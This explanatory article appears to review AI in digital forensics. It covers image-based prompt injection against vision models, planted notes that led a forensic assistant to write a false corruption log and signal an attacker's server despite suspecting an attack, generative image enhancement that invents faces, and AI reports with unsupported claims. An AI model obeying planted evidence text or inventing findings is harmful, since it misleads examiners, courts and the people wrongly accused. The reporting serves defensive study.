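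The models read different messages at different resolutions. When the researchers shrank the pictures from 512 to 64 pixels a side, the outlines disappeared and the models read the shaded text correctly 94 to 100% of the time. A suspect could use this kind of lettering to hide a message from an automated search while keeping it readable to friends. Running the search at both sizes would catch these pictures, though the researchers tried only one style of lettering.

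Hiding a long instruction from people is harder than hiding a single word, because the model has to read enough of it to act on it. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) tested four models with 1,000 harmful requests shown as images of text. Very small text almost never worked, and heavy blur, noise or loss of contrast cut the success rate by 34 to 96%. By contrast, Lu and colleagues found that blurring a false label barely reduced its effect, possibly because one legible word is enough for a label.

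Blurring suspicious text isn't a dependable defence against planted instructions. *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (Balakrishnan and Mendapara, 2026) showed that small pixel changes can make degraded text readable to a model again. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cisco Reveals Security Gaps in Vision Language Models* that these changes raised the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0% to 28% on heavily blurred text.

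A second model may not catch what the first one missed. *Coupled or Independent?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Clusmann and colleagues planted text, some of it in low contrast, in six types of medical image. The text misled the models. For three of the four models, adding a second copy as a supervisor did not solve the problem, because the supervisor was reading the same altered image.

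### Instructions in pictures, then and now

Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, report that instructions blended into ordinary photographs controlled GPT-4-turbo's answer up to 64% of the time. That model is several generations old. The researchers sent it each picture without a question, so the planted instruction didn't have to override another request. To succeed, the instruction only had to make the model print a fixed string of letters instead of describing the photograph.

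Nagaraja and colleagues found that concealing the text made it less effective. Bright, obvious text worked 73 to 100% of the time, depending on the wording. The 64% success rate came from text in a single colour close to that of its surroundings. When they blended each letter into the picture pixel by pixel, the success rate was at most 10%. They estimated distortion from differences in pixel values and do not describe testing whether people noticed the text.

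*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) ran a much harder test on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors. Each model received a picture of a document and a genuine question about it. The planted text had to make the model call a particular software tool with the exact details the attacker specified, though the user had not asked for anything like that.

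| Model | Plain written instruction | Instruction refined by repeated trials | Refined instruction at the lowest contrast tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 47% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 85% | 77% |

Another AI model wrote the refined instructions, revising the planted text after each failure with up to 1,600 queries to the target model per picture. Writing an untested instruction on a picture is therefore a poor attack on these models, but a patient attacker with access to the same model can do far better. Fading the text reduced its effect on Claude and GPT almost as much as it reduced its visibility to people, but Gemini kept following text that a person could easily overlook.

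Pictures can also get past defences that stop ordinary text. Chen and colleagues simulated OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can connect to chat channels, and included its warnings against obeying outside content. Text messages alone never made GPT-5.5 take the attacker's chosen action, but they worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro 32% of the time. Adding a refined picture raised the success rate to 90% on GPT-5.5 and 100% on Gemini.

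Most suspects would be in a weaker position than these attackers because they would have to plant the text before the phone is seized, without knowing the examiner's question or seeing how the model responds. When Chen and colleagues moved refined instructions to other documents with different questions, the success rate was 30% for GPT-5.5 and 56% for Gemini. Instructions refined on Claude worked 20% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini. The team put the pictures in the user's message. They expect less success when a software tool delivers the picture, as it would in many forensic systems, because developers train models to give tool results less authority than the user.

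### When the suspect writes the evidence

People who use AI agents can reduce the risk of prompt injection by keeping the agents away from untrusted material. An examiner can't do that, because the job is to closely read a seized phone whose contents the suspect controlled until the police took it. Breitinger and colleagues therefore treat all the evidence as potentially hostile, whether the person shaping it is the owner, an accomplice, or someone hoping to frame the owner.

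They also think a suspect could test planted text at home beforehand. A company that sells forensic software may ship the same model and built-in instructions to every customer, so someone who obtains a copy can repeat the test as often as they like, much as Chen and colleagues did. The suspect still has to guess which product and version investigators will use, and an update may stop the planted text from working.

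Investigators already know many ways to sabotage evidence, which they call anti-forensics. Breitinger and colleagues sort them into five techniques, based on what could go wrong as evidence passes from the device to the person or program that reads it. The evidence may no longer exist, the reader may not find it, or the reader may not process all of it. If the reader does find and process all of it, the evidence may still mislead the reader or take control of what the reader does.

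| Technique | Familiar form | Form aimed at a model |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction | Wiping a phone, or setting it to erase itself after failed unlock attempts | None; the evidence is gone before anyone reads it |
| Hiding | Encryption | Writing saved as a picture, when the model accepts only text |
| Obstruction | A file that crashes forensic software | More text than the model can take in, or than the software passes on |
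| Modification | A false timestamp, an invented chat, or a real receipt planted as an alibi | A false claim that the model accepts |
| Injection | A file that exploits a flaw in a forensic tool | An instruction that the model follows |

Small pixel changes that make a model misread a photograph count as modification, because the model still works normally but reaches a wrong conclusion. Planted instructions are the only technique that arose with generative models.

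The same text can count as different techniques depending on whether a model or an examiner reads it. For example, white text on a white page that instructs a model to ignore a file is an injection attack on the model, but it also counts as hiding because the examiner can't see it. If a visible note says that someone has already checked a file and found it irrelevant, an examiner would treat this as a claim to verify, but a model might treat it as an instruction to skip the file.

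Defenders can't always tell from the wording of planted text which effect it will have. This matters because many defences look for instructions, and a false claim contains none. However, false claims don't always work. Breitinger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Thornton in which planted comments saying that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight models.

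### One file, three readers

An attack on a model is most dangerous when the examiner can't see it. Breitinger and colleagues set out what each reader would notice in a basic workflow, where software extracts text and metadata but doesn't recognise writing in pictures, and the examiner looks at files as they normally appear on screen. "Hidden" means the reader processes the item but can't recognise the problem from it alone. "Unreachable" means the reader can't examine the item at all.

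| Item in the file | Extraction software | Examiner | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| File name | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| White text on a white page | Visible | Hidden | Visible |
| Location data in a photograph | Visible | Hidden | Visible if the software passes it on |
| Look-alike letters from another alphabet | Unreachable | Hidden | Visible, unless the software converts them first |
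| Writing saved as a picture | Unreachable | Visible | Visible only if the model reads images |
| Faint writing in a picture | Unreachable | Hidden | Visible if the model reads images |
| Small pixel changes | Unreachable | Hidden | Hidden |

The original table is based on a text-only model but lists faint writing in a picture as visible to it. Only a model that reads images could see that writing, so the entry above includes this condition.

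A PDF might contain a photograph of a warehouse, a visible paragraph about a holiday, and a hidden sentence in white text saying that the photograph shows a hotel. An examiner who opens the file sees the photograph and the paragraph but not the hidden sentence. The extraction software copies both pieces of text but gets nothing from the photograph, so a text-only model receives the false description without the image that would expose it. If the examiner asks the model for pictures of warehouses, it may miss this one, and the examiner may never open the file.

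Sometimes the model is in the best position to find a contradiction. A photograph of a snowy street might carry location data for a tropical city. The examiner may look only at the picture, and the extraction software may read only the coordinates, but a model that receives both can compare them. The attack still succeeds if the model accepts one version and doesn't mention the conflict.

The table describes one set of tools, so a laboratory would need to make its own version and look for rows where the model can read something the examiner can't.

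### Three attacks on a forensic assistant

Breitinger and colleagues then tried three attacks in a working system. They connected the forensic program Autopsy to a small open model, Gemma 4 12B, running on the examiner's computer. The connection gave the model 18 tools that could search and read the case but not change it. The evidence was synthetic, and the planted notes were ordinary text files that anyone could open.

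**Relabelled photographs.** The disk contained two photographs of rhinoceroses and a note written to look like the output of an automatic picture classifier. The note falsely labelled the animals as triceratopses and included an instruction for the model to disregard the earlier label. When the examiner asked whether the case contained any pictures classified as rhinos, the model answered no and repeated the note's explanation about the animals' skulls.

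An examiner who read the answer with any care would have checked it, because a triceratops is an easy error to spot and the answer cited the note it relied on. An examiner would be less likely to check a claim about something more ordinary, such as the make of a car.

Gemma 4 12B can read images, but it never received the photographs because the connection to Autopsy returned every file as text. In the formula from Barua and colleagues, the image's contribution was therefore zero, and there was no visual evidence to counter the note. Instructing the model to check the pictures before answering would have been useless because it had no way to do so.

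When Breitinger and colleagues gave Gemma 4 12B a tool for opening the images, the model now flagged that the note contradicted the photographs. They tried this remedy on two models, but it worked on only one. A model needs access to the evidence to check a false label, but the sticky-note tests show that models can receive a clear picture and still follow the words. Image access also exposes the model to writing inside the pictures and to small pixel changes, which could not affect it when it received only text.

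For the second attack, the examiner had also given the model permission to write files in a folder on the examiner's computer. An examiner might plausibly do this because the Autopsy connection provides no way to save notes. The planted text falsely stated that copying the disk had produced an integrity error and that the model had to record the error before reporting any findings.

The suspect couldn't have known the name of the examiner's folder, so the text didn't give one. The model listed the folders it could use, chose one, and wrote in a new log there that the disk image was badly corrupted and the extracted data was unreliable.

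The evidence was unchanged, and its hash would still have matched. But the laboratory's own software had written a file to the laboratory's computer that cast doubt on the whole examination. A colleague who found the file later might waste days looking for a fault, and a defence lawyer might ask why the laboratory had ignored a critical error.

**A signal to the suspect.** In the third attack, the model had a tool for retrieving web pages. A planted note claimed that the case belonged to a quality-control programme and that the model had to register its review at a web address before giving a final answer. The model requested the address, and the request reached a server the researchers controlled.

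A suspect could learn from a request like this that someone is examining the device, and perhaps have time to delete online accounts or warn other people. Officers put a seized phone in a signal-blocking bag to prevent outside contact, but the bag could not block this request because the examiner's own computer sent it. Many laboratories keep examination machines off the internet, which would have stopped it.

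### The model that suspected an attack

In the third attack, the model wrote in its reasoning that the note might be an attack, but it still followed the note's instructions and made the request.

This suggests that getting better at recognising planted instructions won't be enough to make models safe, because recognition only helps if it changes what the model does next. Here nothing in the system required the model to stop or ask the examiner when it had doubts, and the note presented the request as a routine step without which the review would be rejected. These conditions may explain why the model followed the note, but a single run can't establish that, and a model's written reasoning isn't necessarily a full account of what produced its action.

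An examiner who read the doubt written in the reasoning before approving the request could have refused it. A saved record of the reasoning would also help explain afterwards why the laboratory's computer had contacted an unknown server, but a laboratory that keeps only final answers would not have that record.

### What the attacks depended on

The paper reports a single live run of each demonstration, so it gives no success rates. In wider testing, all three attacks also worked on the larger Gemma 4 26B. Relabelling the photographs worked on Ministral 3 8B, and the other two attacks worked on Qwen 3.8 27B and gpt-oss-20b. All these models are small enough to run on a well-equipped desktop computer, so they appeal to laboratories that can't send evidence to an outside company. Results could depend on whether the model's "thinking" mode was on.

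Some attempts failed, on both small disk images and full Windows systems, because the model never read the planted note or never found the photographs. A model that only lists file names is safe from text inside the files. A more thorough assistant will read more planted text, so laboratories can't run a complete search without some exposure to it.

For the attack to succeed, a model had to read the planted note and then follow it. Some models treated the note as untrusted, while others followed it and cited it as their reason. Larger models complied less often. Breitinger and colleagues suggest that the attacks work on a narrow range of models, those capable enough to find the note but not to recognise the deception.

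Chen and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on that upper limit. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are far more capable than a 12-billion-parameter model and almost always ignored plain instructions in pictures, but refined instructions worked on them nearly half the time. The notes in the forensic demonstrations were closer to the plain kind, so the larger models' resistance to them is weak evidence of how they would handle text that someone had tested on the same product for weeks.

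The last condition was that the examiner had connected any tools the attack needed and approved their use. The false error log needed a tool that could write files, and the signal to the suspect needed one that could reach the internet. By default, the software asked for approval before each use of a tool, but the examiner could also allow everything with one click. A tired examiner may do so, especially given automation bias, the tendency to check an automated result less than one's own work. The relabelled photographs needed no extra permission, because the model only had to read the note and answer.

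Forensic guidance does not yet address planted text. SOLVE-IT, a public knowledge base of forensic techniques and their weaknesses, already had an entry on using AI to question case data, but none of the 34 weaknesses it listed involved evidence that someone had prepared to manipulate the model. Breitinger and colleagues have proposed four additions covering omitted results, invented results, damage to data on the examiner's computer, and signals sent online. They have not yet tested the commercial products that many laboratories would buy.

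## Image enhancement that invents detail

Generative enhancement can turn a blurred face into a clear but false one even if the suspect hasn't tampered with the image. A small picture doesn't hold enough information to determine a sharp one, so some of the detail has to come from photographs of other people.

### Sixty-four equations for 4,096 unknowns

Take a grey photograph of a face, 64 by 64 pixels. It has 4,096 brightness values, each between 0 (black) and 255 (white). To shrink it to 8 by 8, software can divide it into 64 square blocks of 64 pixels and replace each block with its average. Anyone who wants the original back then has one equation per block:

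(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₆₄) / 64 = y

The examiner knows the average y but none of the 64 pixel values. The whole picture gives 64 equations for 4,096 unknowns, so 4,032 of the values could be chosen freely.

In a block with an average pixel value of 128, every pixel could be 128, or half could be 108 and the other half 148, in any arrangement. One arrangement could show the edge of a nostril and another a scar. A single block can be split into equal lighter and darker halves in about 1.8 billion billion ways, all of which shrink to the same grey square.

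Anyone who knows what faces look like can rule out most of these solutions, which look like static, but more than one remains. If 200 numbers were enough to describe any face, 64 equations would generally leave 136 of them undetermined. Velan, Fontani and colleagues (2022) call the problem "ill-posed" in *Does Deep Learning-Based Super-Resolution Help Humans With Face Recognition?* because one small image corresponds to many large ones.

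Surveillance footage is harder still. *A Step Forward Towards Trustworthy Risk-Aware Facial Retrieval (RA-FR)* (2026), which describes a system for searching faces in such footage, models the damage as:

y = (x ∗ k)↓s + n

Here x is the sharp face, k the blur, ↓s the shrinking and n the noise. The worked example had no noise, and the examiner knew exactly how the software had shrunk the picture. With a real camera, the software has to estimate the blur and the noise as well as the face.

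Video can supply more equations. If the face moves by a fraction of a pixel between two frames, each frame averages slightly different blocks. Software that combines the frames can then recover detail that the camera did record but that can't be recovered from a single frame.

### Formulas and guesses

Interpolation enlarges a picture by applying a fixed formula to the recorded pixels. The nearest-neighbour method copies the closest pixel, while the bilinear and bicubic methods take weighted averages of several. If two neighbouring pixels have values of 100 and 140, bilinear interpolation puts 110 a quarter of the way from the first to the second, and any examiner using the same formula will get the same result. Resch points out in *When AI Invents the Pixels* that these methods add pixels but bring in nothing from other pictures. An enlarged face stays blurry, which is a fair indication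 of how little the camera recorded.

Generative enhancement fills the gap with patterns learned from a very large number of other images. In terms of probability, an ideal tool of this kind would choose a sharp image x for the recorded image y according to:

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) × p(x)

The first term on the right measures how well x fits the recording. The second measures how common images like x are in what the model has learned. If two faces, A and B, fit the recording equally well, the first term cancels:

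p(A | y) / p(B | y) = p(A) / p(B)

If the training data contains nine times as many faces like A as like B, the model should draw A nine times out of ten, regardless of who was photographed.

An examiner can shrink the enhanced picture back to the recording's size and compare the two. A clear mismatch proves that the enhanced picture contradicts the recording, but a match proves very little because A and B would both pass.

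Developers of these tools often acknowledge that they invent detail. *A Step Forward Towards Trustworthy Risk-Aware Facial Retrieval (RA-FR)* says its method "generates missing high-frequency details (hallucination)" within identity constraints, though for an unknown person those constraints can only come from the damaged picture. *HDRFace* (2026) reports that, with another restoration model, the true face stays ambiguous once the input has lost the cues to identity. Even when that model preserved the overall face, it could invent eye corners, earrings or the alignment of teeth. Eric Yang, chief executive of Topaz Labs, which sells popular enhancement software, told the International Documentary Association that enhancement synthesises detail rather than finding it.

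Resch describes a proof, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, that uncertainty must grow as restored images become more realistic. Perfect realism carries at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the restoration problem.

A calculation with one pixel gives the same factor of two. Suppose the pixel's true value is equally likely to be 100 or 140. A tool that answers 120 produces blur and is always off by 20, a squared error of 400. A tool whose output must look real has to pick 100 or 140, which produces a crisp edge. It is exactly right half the time and off by 40 the other half, for an average squared error of 800.

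Standard image-quality scores may miss invented detail that looks sharp. *HalluGen* (2025) reports that existing scores failed to reveal such detail, although the tests covered only MR scans.

### A clearer suspect and an unmasked agent

On 10 September 2025, a gunman killed the activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University. The FBI released grainy security camera images of a "person of interest", and users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to sharpen them. PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter* reports that Grok gave the man a different person's face, replaced the flag design on his shirt with random shapes and changed his sunglasses. After another request, Grok made him look like the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro.

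The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Utah shared one of these pictures on Facebook as a "much clearer image of the suspect", with the Grok watermark still on it. The office later edited the post to say that the picture appeared to be AI-enhanced. DW's *Fact check* (2025) found that the sheriff's picture showed a watch and a person in the background, neither of which was in the original. FOX 13's local report from the manhunt, *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect*, also documented the post.

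Police arrested a suspect and released his mugshot on 12 September. People noticed that the mouth, chin and nose differed from the AI version and concluded that the FBI had the wrong man, although the mugshot was genuine and the AI had invented the face in its version.

In January 2026, a masked agent of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, and X users asked Grok to "unmask" him. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that the face Grok generated spread together with the name Steve Grove. At least two men with that name, a gun shop owner in Missouri and the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, received angry messages although they had nothing to do with the case. NPR, the *Star Tribune* and others identified the agent as Jonathan Ross.

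Researchers have since written that the unmasked picture led to the misidentification. NPR reports more cautiously that the origin of the name was not immediately clear. Someone may have matched the invented face to a real man or attached a rumour to it, but either way the picture gave people a face to connect with the accusation.

The practice continued. In February, Gizmodo's *World's Dumbest People Think They Can Solve the Nancy Guthrie Ransom Case* described users asking Grok to remove the mask from a figure filmed by a doorbell camera outside a missing woman's home.

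### Testing the unmasking tools

After the Minnesota case, Cooper and Farid (2026) tested whether commercial tools can reconstruct a hidden face well enough to identify the person. They tested OpenAI's gpt-image-1.5, Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image and Grok on three collections of photographs.

The first collection contained 400 people, divided equally between women and men and among four racial groups. Software removed everything below the bridge of the nose, and the tools filled in the missing part. Grok had no programming interface for editing images, so the researchers ran only 80 of the faces through its website. The second collection held two ordinary photographs of each of 100 people, which showed how closely two real photographs of the same person match. The third paired photographs of 91 US senators wearing real face masks with their official portraits.

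The researchers measured the match with ArcFace, a face recognition system that turns each face into an embedding of 512 numbers. The score is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which ranges from −1 to 1. Two photographs of the same person averaged 0.71, and photographs of two different people of the same gender and race averaged 0.04. The reconstructed halves averaged 0.52 for Gemini, 0.51 for Grok and 0.34 for ChatGPT. These scores may overstate the match, because the reconstructed face kept the pose and lighting of the photograph it was compared with. However, reconstructing a face is harder when half of it has been removed than when that half is covered by a mask that still shows its outline.

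The senators' photographs have neither problem. Their unmasked faces scored an average of 0.41 with ChatGPT and 0.37 with Gemini, about halfway between the scores for a stranger and a match. Cooper and Farid then set cut-offs for declaring two faces the same person and counted how many true matches each cut-off would miss. They repeated the test with a newer recognition system, AdaFace.

| Wrong-person matches the cut-off allows | Ordinary photo pairs missed (ArcFace) | Unmasked senators missed (ArcFace) | Unmasked senators missed (AdaFace) |
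|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0% | 8.1% | 6.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0% | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% | 28.6% | 23.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0006% | 40.7% | 33.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0049% | 52.3% | 44.5% |

At the cut-off in the top row, unmasking finds the right senator about 92% of the time, but a search of a million faces would also return about 10,000 wrong people. The strictest cut-off would return about one wrong person and miss the right one more than half the time.

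The invented part of the face may have contributed little even to the 92%. A masked senator's eyes and forehead are visible, and Cooper and Farid don't report how well the masked photographs matched before the tools changed them, so we can't tell whether the new mouth and chin helped. The researchers also set the cut-offs using pairs of real photographs, so the rate of wrong matches could be higher for invented faces. And senators are famous enough that the tools may have learned their faces in training, which wouldn't be true of most suspects.

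The results varied when the researchers repeated a request. They had ChatGPT unmask one senator 100 times, and the scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.54, with an average of 0.42. On the study's rounded figures, the strictest cut-off is also about 0.42, so roughly half of the attempts would have counted as the senator. Gemini's scores varied a little less, from 0.21 to 0.36. If a user generates several faces and keeps the one that resembles a person they already suspect, the match results from that selection.

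Cooper and Farid acknowledge that newer tools may do better, but they argue that the difficulty comes more from the problem itself than from the limits of the model. This is consistent with the arithmetic of the shrunken face. A mask is the extreme case, because the camera records nothing of what is behind it.

### Why studies of enhancement disagree

Whether enhancement can help is less settled for blurred faces than for hidden ones, because the camera has recorded some information about a blurred face. Velan and colleagues tested whether enhancement helps people use that information. They shrank photographs of 30 celebrities to 20 by 20 or 32 by 32 pixels, then enlarged them eightfold with either bicubic interpolation or one of two neural networks. Each volunteer saw half of the faces in each form. The researchers excluded nine of the 135 volunteers, whose answers were mostly blank or jokes.

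The neural networks' pictures looked much better, but people recognised the faces in them about one percentage point less often on average. The effect varied widely from face to face. Enhancement raised recognition of Bruce Willis by 32 points and lowered it by 25 for Hillary Clinton, whom the network had made look younger. Tommy Lee Jones is the most troubling case for an examiner, because his enhanced picture looked good even though the network had changed the shape of his eyes and mouth, and recognition fell by 14 points.

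Velan and colleagues suspect that the networks make faces look more average and remove the distinctive features people use to recognise them. They also suggest that the human visual system may already do some of the same filling-in. Three of the four researchers worked for Amped Software, a forensic video company, and both networks are now old. Naming a celebrity is also easier than recognising a stranger. The researchers make an exception for number plates, where earlier research found that neural networks clearly helped, because the lettering is standard and there are far fewer possible readings for a network trained on it.

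Ugail, Alawar and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable result in *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement Under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition*. They damaged photographs in seven ways, including blur, noise and repeated JPEG compression, and restored them with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. The accuracy of ArcFace, a face recognition model, rose from 29.1% to 84.5%.

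The test differs from casework in several ways. The photographs come from Labelled Faces in the Wild, a collection of web pictures mostly of public figures. Software applied one kind of damage at a time, whereas real security footage may suffer from a poor lens, low light, motion and compression all at once. Ugail and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they used only one recognition system. Dubai Police, who employed three of the five researchers, funded the work.

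The paper reports 24,000 matching attempts for 3,000 people, which is one attempt per person for each of the seven kinds of damage and one for the undamaged photograph. That suggests every attempt compared two pictures of the same person. If so, the study can't show how often enhancement makes a stranger match, an error that could lead police to the wrong person. The reported precision is below 100%, which implies some wrong matches, but the researchers don't explain how those matches arose.

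Every success rate in the breakdown by type of damage is also a multiple of 1/21. For example, 4.8% is 1 in 21, 71.4% is 15 in 21 and 90.5% is 19 in 21. Rates from 3,000 people would almost never all be multiples of 1/21, so the breakdown probably comes from 21 faces. With so few faces, a measured rate of 71.4% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 86%, so the paper's narrow margins of error can't be right for these figures.

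The overall averages include the undamaged photographs, which scored 100% before and after enhancement. Without them, the improvement is larger, with the average rising from about 21% to 82%. A gain of that size may be real even in a small sample, but it was measured on artificially damaged photographs.

Enhancement can help a recognition system without adding any information about the person. If the tool has never learned the person's face, then:

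information about identity in the enhanced image ≤ information about identity in the recorded image

But a system trained on clean photographs may perform poorly on a noisy one. Cleaning up the picture can put the surviving information into a form the system handles better, but it risks destroying some of that information. Whether the gain outweighs the loss should depend on how poorly the system performed before the cleanup.

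Norman and Farid (2025) found this pattern in *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* They used line-ups of six photographs, one of the right person and five chosen for their resemblance to the picture that ArcFace had to match. ArcFace chose correctly 89.5% of the time. When the researchers turned every face in the line-up to the front and restored it with AI tools, accuracy fell to 77.8%. When they restored only the line-ups that another model predicted ArcFace would get wrong, accuracy rose from 89.5% to 92.8%. Ugail and colleagues started from pictures that ArcFace could seldom match, so restoration could correct many failures but spoil few correct matches.

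Results on artificially damaged photographs may not carry over to real footage either. *Surveillance Face Recognition Challenge*, a 2018 study, found that sharpening tools gave at most a marginal gain on web photographs shrunk by software, and did worse on faces from real surveillance cameras. Those tools are long out of date, but none of the newer studies tests whether the gap has closed.

Some uses of image enhancement need less invented detail. *FlowID* (Ripoll, Bertoin and colleagues, 2026) describes a generative tool that removes injuries from photographs of the dead so that institutions can publish them to seek an identification. The tool, developed with a member of the International Committee of the Red Cross, changes only the damaged regions and leaves identifying features alone. If a relative recognizes the person, investigators can check the identification against dental records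 or DNA, which makes an error easier to catch than one in a picture of an unknown suspect.

### Detail that changes before anyone opens the file

An examiner can go back to the original of an enhanced photograph, but AI compression may leave no original. A neural network condenses the picture into a short code when a device saves it, and a second network rebuilds the picture from that code when someone opens it. If the device keeps only the code, nobody can compare the rebuilt picture with what the sensor recorded. The hash would still match, as with any change made before seizure.

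In *Polished pixels*, Bergmann, Moussa and Rieß (2026) tested six AI compression methods, including the recently standardised JPEG AI, on pictures of irises, fingerprints, fabrics and tattoos. At strong compression, tattoos came out with the wrong colours or shapes. Recognition rates fell when the original picture had few identifying features, as with low-resolution irises.

The type of error depended on what the developers had trained the network to minimise. Networks trained only to reduce the squared error of each pixel tended to leave out important details, while those also trained to make their output look similar to the original could invent features. In the single-pixel example, answering 120 minimises squared error but loses the edge, while choosing 100 or 140 keeps a sharp edge that may be false.

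Ordinary JPEG compression also discards detail, but heavy compression leaves visible blocks, so an examiner can see that the fine structure is unreliable. There is no such visible sign when a tattoo is drawn cleanly in the wrong shape. The findings matter most for strongly compressed files, and they don't show how many cameras or phones use these methods today. An examiner relying on a small mark will need to know which method the device used.

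### State v. Puloka

In the best-known court case on AI-enhanced video, it was the defence that wanted to use it. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, had charged a man named Puloka with killing three people outside a sports bar. He claimed self-defence, and his lawyers argued that a bystander's roughly ten-second iPhone video would show him trying to calm the situation before he fired. The video was blurry, so they hired Brian Racherbaeumer to improve it with Topaz Video AI and Adobe Premiere Pro. He enhanced seven videos in all, according to KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video*.

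Racherbaeumer had worked with video since 1993 and described himself as a videographer and filmmaker. He testified that the tool added sharpness, definition and smoother edges. He acknowledged that he had no forensic training and didn't know what videos the developer had trained the model on or whether it used generative AI.

The state's expert, Grant Fredericks, was a certified forensic video analyst who had testified about equally often for each side over his career. He told the court that Topaz had multiplied the number of pixels in each frame by about 16, added information that was not in the original, and removed some of the original information. According to Casebriefsco's *State v. Puloka*, he also said that objects no longer kept their original shape and colour. The process had also removed the traces showing which frames the video format had stored directly and which it had predicted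 from neighbouring frames.

The factor of 16 means that about 15 of every 16 pixels were new, but bicubic interpolation to the same size would add just as many. Fredericks's stronger point was that an analyst can document and repeat the accepted methods, including nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic interpolation, while nobody in the courtroom could explain how Topaz had chosen its pixels.

On 29 March 2024, the court excluded the enhanced video. Washington courts apply the Frye standard, under which the relevant scientific community must generally accept a new technique. The defence relied on a tool that video producers use widely, but the court held that the relevant community was forensic video analysts. They had not reviewed the tool, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it. The defence offered no validation tests or scientific publications supporting the tool's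 use in forensic work.

The court also found that the enhanced video could mislead jurors, because it used opaque methods to represent "what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown", and that the risk of prejudice, confusion and a "trial within a trial" about the software outweighed any small value the video had as evidence. Both sides could still use the original video, and another defence expert could base his testimony on it. The jury convicted Puloka in May 2024, and he was sentenced to life without parole.

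One trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and this one rested partly on how little the defence could show about the tool. Resch, writing for defence lawyers in early 2026, knew of no published US decision that had approved generatively enhanced video as trial evidence. In a companion article, *Digital Parallel Construction*, Resch warns that police can enhance an image to generate a lead and leave that step out of their report, so courts may never rule on it. The defence would then see the resulting evidence but not the invented image that led police to it.

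## AI-written findings that the evidence does not support

An examiner who asks a generative model to draft the report on a seized phone may get several pages of orderly findings, including some that the model invented. A statement in an AI-written report is an unsupported claim if nothing in the examined evidence backs it. The claim might be true, but the examiner who signs the report can't show a court how anyone knows it.

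An AI model can report findings that the evidence does not support even when nobody has planted text in the evidence or otherwise tampered with it. Language models produce likely words, and in a forensic report these include names, times and motives, whether or not the phone being examined contains them. A model may describe a parked car from a photograph it never received, or misread a license plate in a photograph that has been shrunk. It may also cite a file that isn't on the phone, or a real file that doesn't contain the stated fact.

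A model may also write that a phone's owner drove to the car park on Friday, when the phone holds only a photograph taken there that day. The sentence looks sound because the place and date are right, but the model has presented an inference about who went there and how as something the phone recorded.

### Two phones and 612 claims

*Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) counts unsupported claims in six AI-written reports. Three models each wrote one report on each of two phones.

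The first phone's data came from a public Android 13 collection. The researchers extracted it with standard forensic software, reviewed it by hand and gave the models 2,192 records. They also listed 27 facts that a report should contain, all related to the calling and messaging service Google Voice, but did not give the models this list.

The second phone was an old LG that belonged to one of the researchers. The researchers gave the models 65 records from it, having decided beforehand that none justified a reportable finding. A good report would have said only that. Real cases seldom have so little to report, and the researchers meant this one as a stress test.

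Each model was instructed to use only the supplied evidence, cite it, avoid unsupported interpretation and state where the evidence was insufficient. The researchers then split the reports into 612 claims and checked each one.

| Phone and model | Supported | Unsupported | Contradicted | Overstated or incomplete | Excluded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, Gemini | 156 | 43 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 203 |
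| Public, Llama | 85 | 56 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 142 |
| Public, Qwen | 175 | 26 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 202 |
| LG, Gemini | 4 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| LG, Llama | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 20 |
| LG, Qwen | 4 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| All | 424 | 163 | 4 | 4 | 17 | 612 |

The LG phone contained nothing to report, but the models still made 65 claims about it. Of these, 38 were unsupported and one contradicted the evidence. The researchers excluded 17 of Llama's claims because they had no factual substance. The eight supported claims were presumably accurate technical details that didn't belong in a report, since the label shows only whether the evidence backs a claim.

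Across both phones, 163 claims were unsupported and only four contradicted the evidence. An examiner who checks a draft only for conflicts with the records would therefore miss nearly all of the errors. The examiner has to look for evidence that supports each sentence, which takes much longer.

These rates may not apply to the best current models. Das and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (a light model), Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (from 2024) and a 2025 version of Qwen3. The last two are open models, though, which laboratories may run in-house. The study also had only one report for each combination of model and phone, so it doesn't measure how much the results would vary between runs.

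### Following one claim through the check

Suppose a draft about the car's owner states that he called a garage at 14:05 on 3 March to arrange a sale, and cites record 812. Das and colleagues' method would treat the sentence as follows.

A reviewer first splits an AI-written finding into statements that can each be true or false alone. For example, the finding that a phone's owner called a garage at 14:05 on 3 March to arrange a sale contains three statements: the phone called the garage's number at that time, the owner made the call, and the purpose was to arrange a sale. Without this step, a reader who finds the first statement credible could accept the other two without checking them.

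The reviewer then looks up record 812. If it doesn't exist or describes a different call, the citation is invalid. The method scores the citation separately from the claim, because the call may be real but be in record 821. An invented record is much more serious than a mistyped number, so an investigator has to find out which one made the citation invalid.

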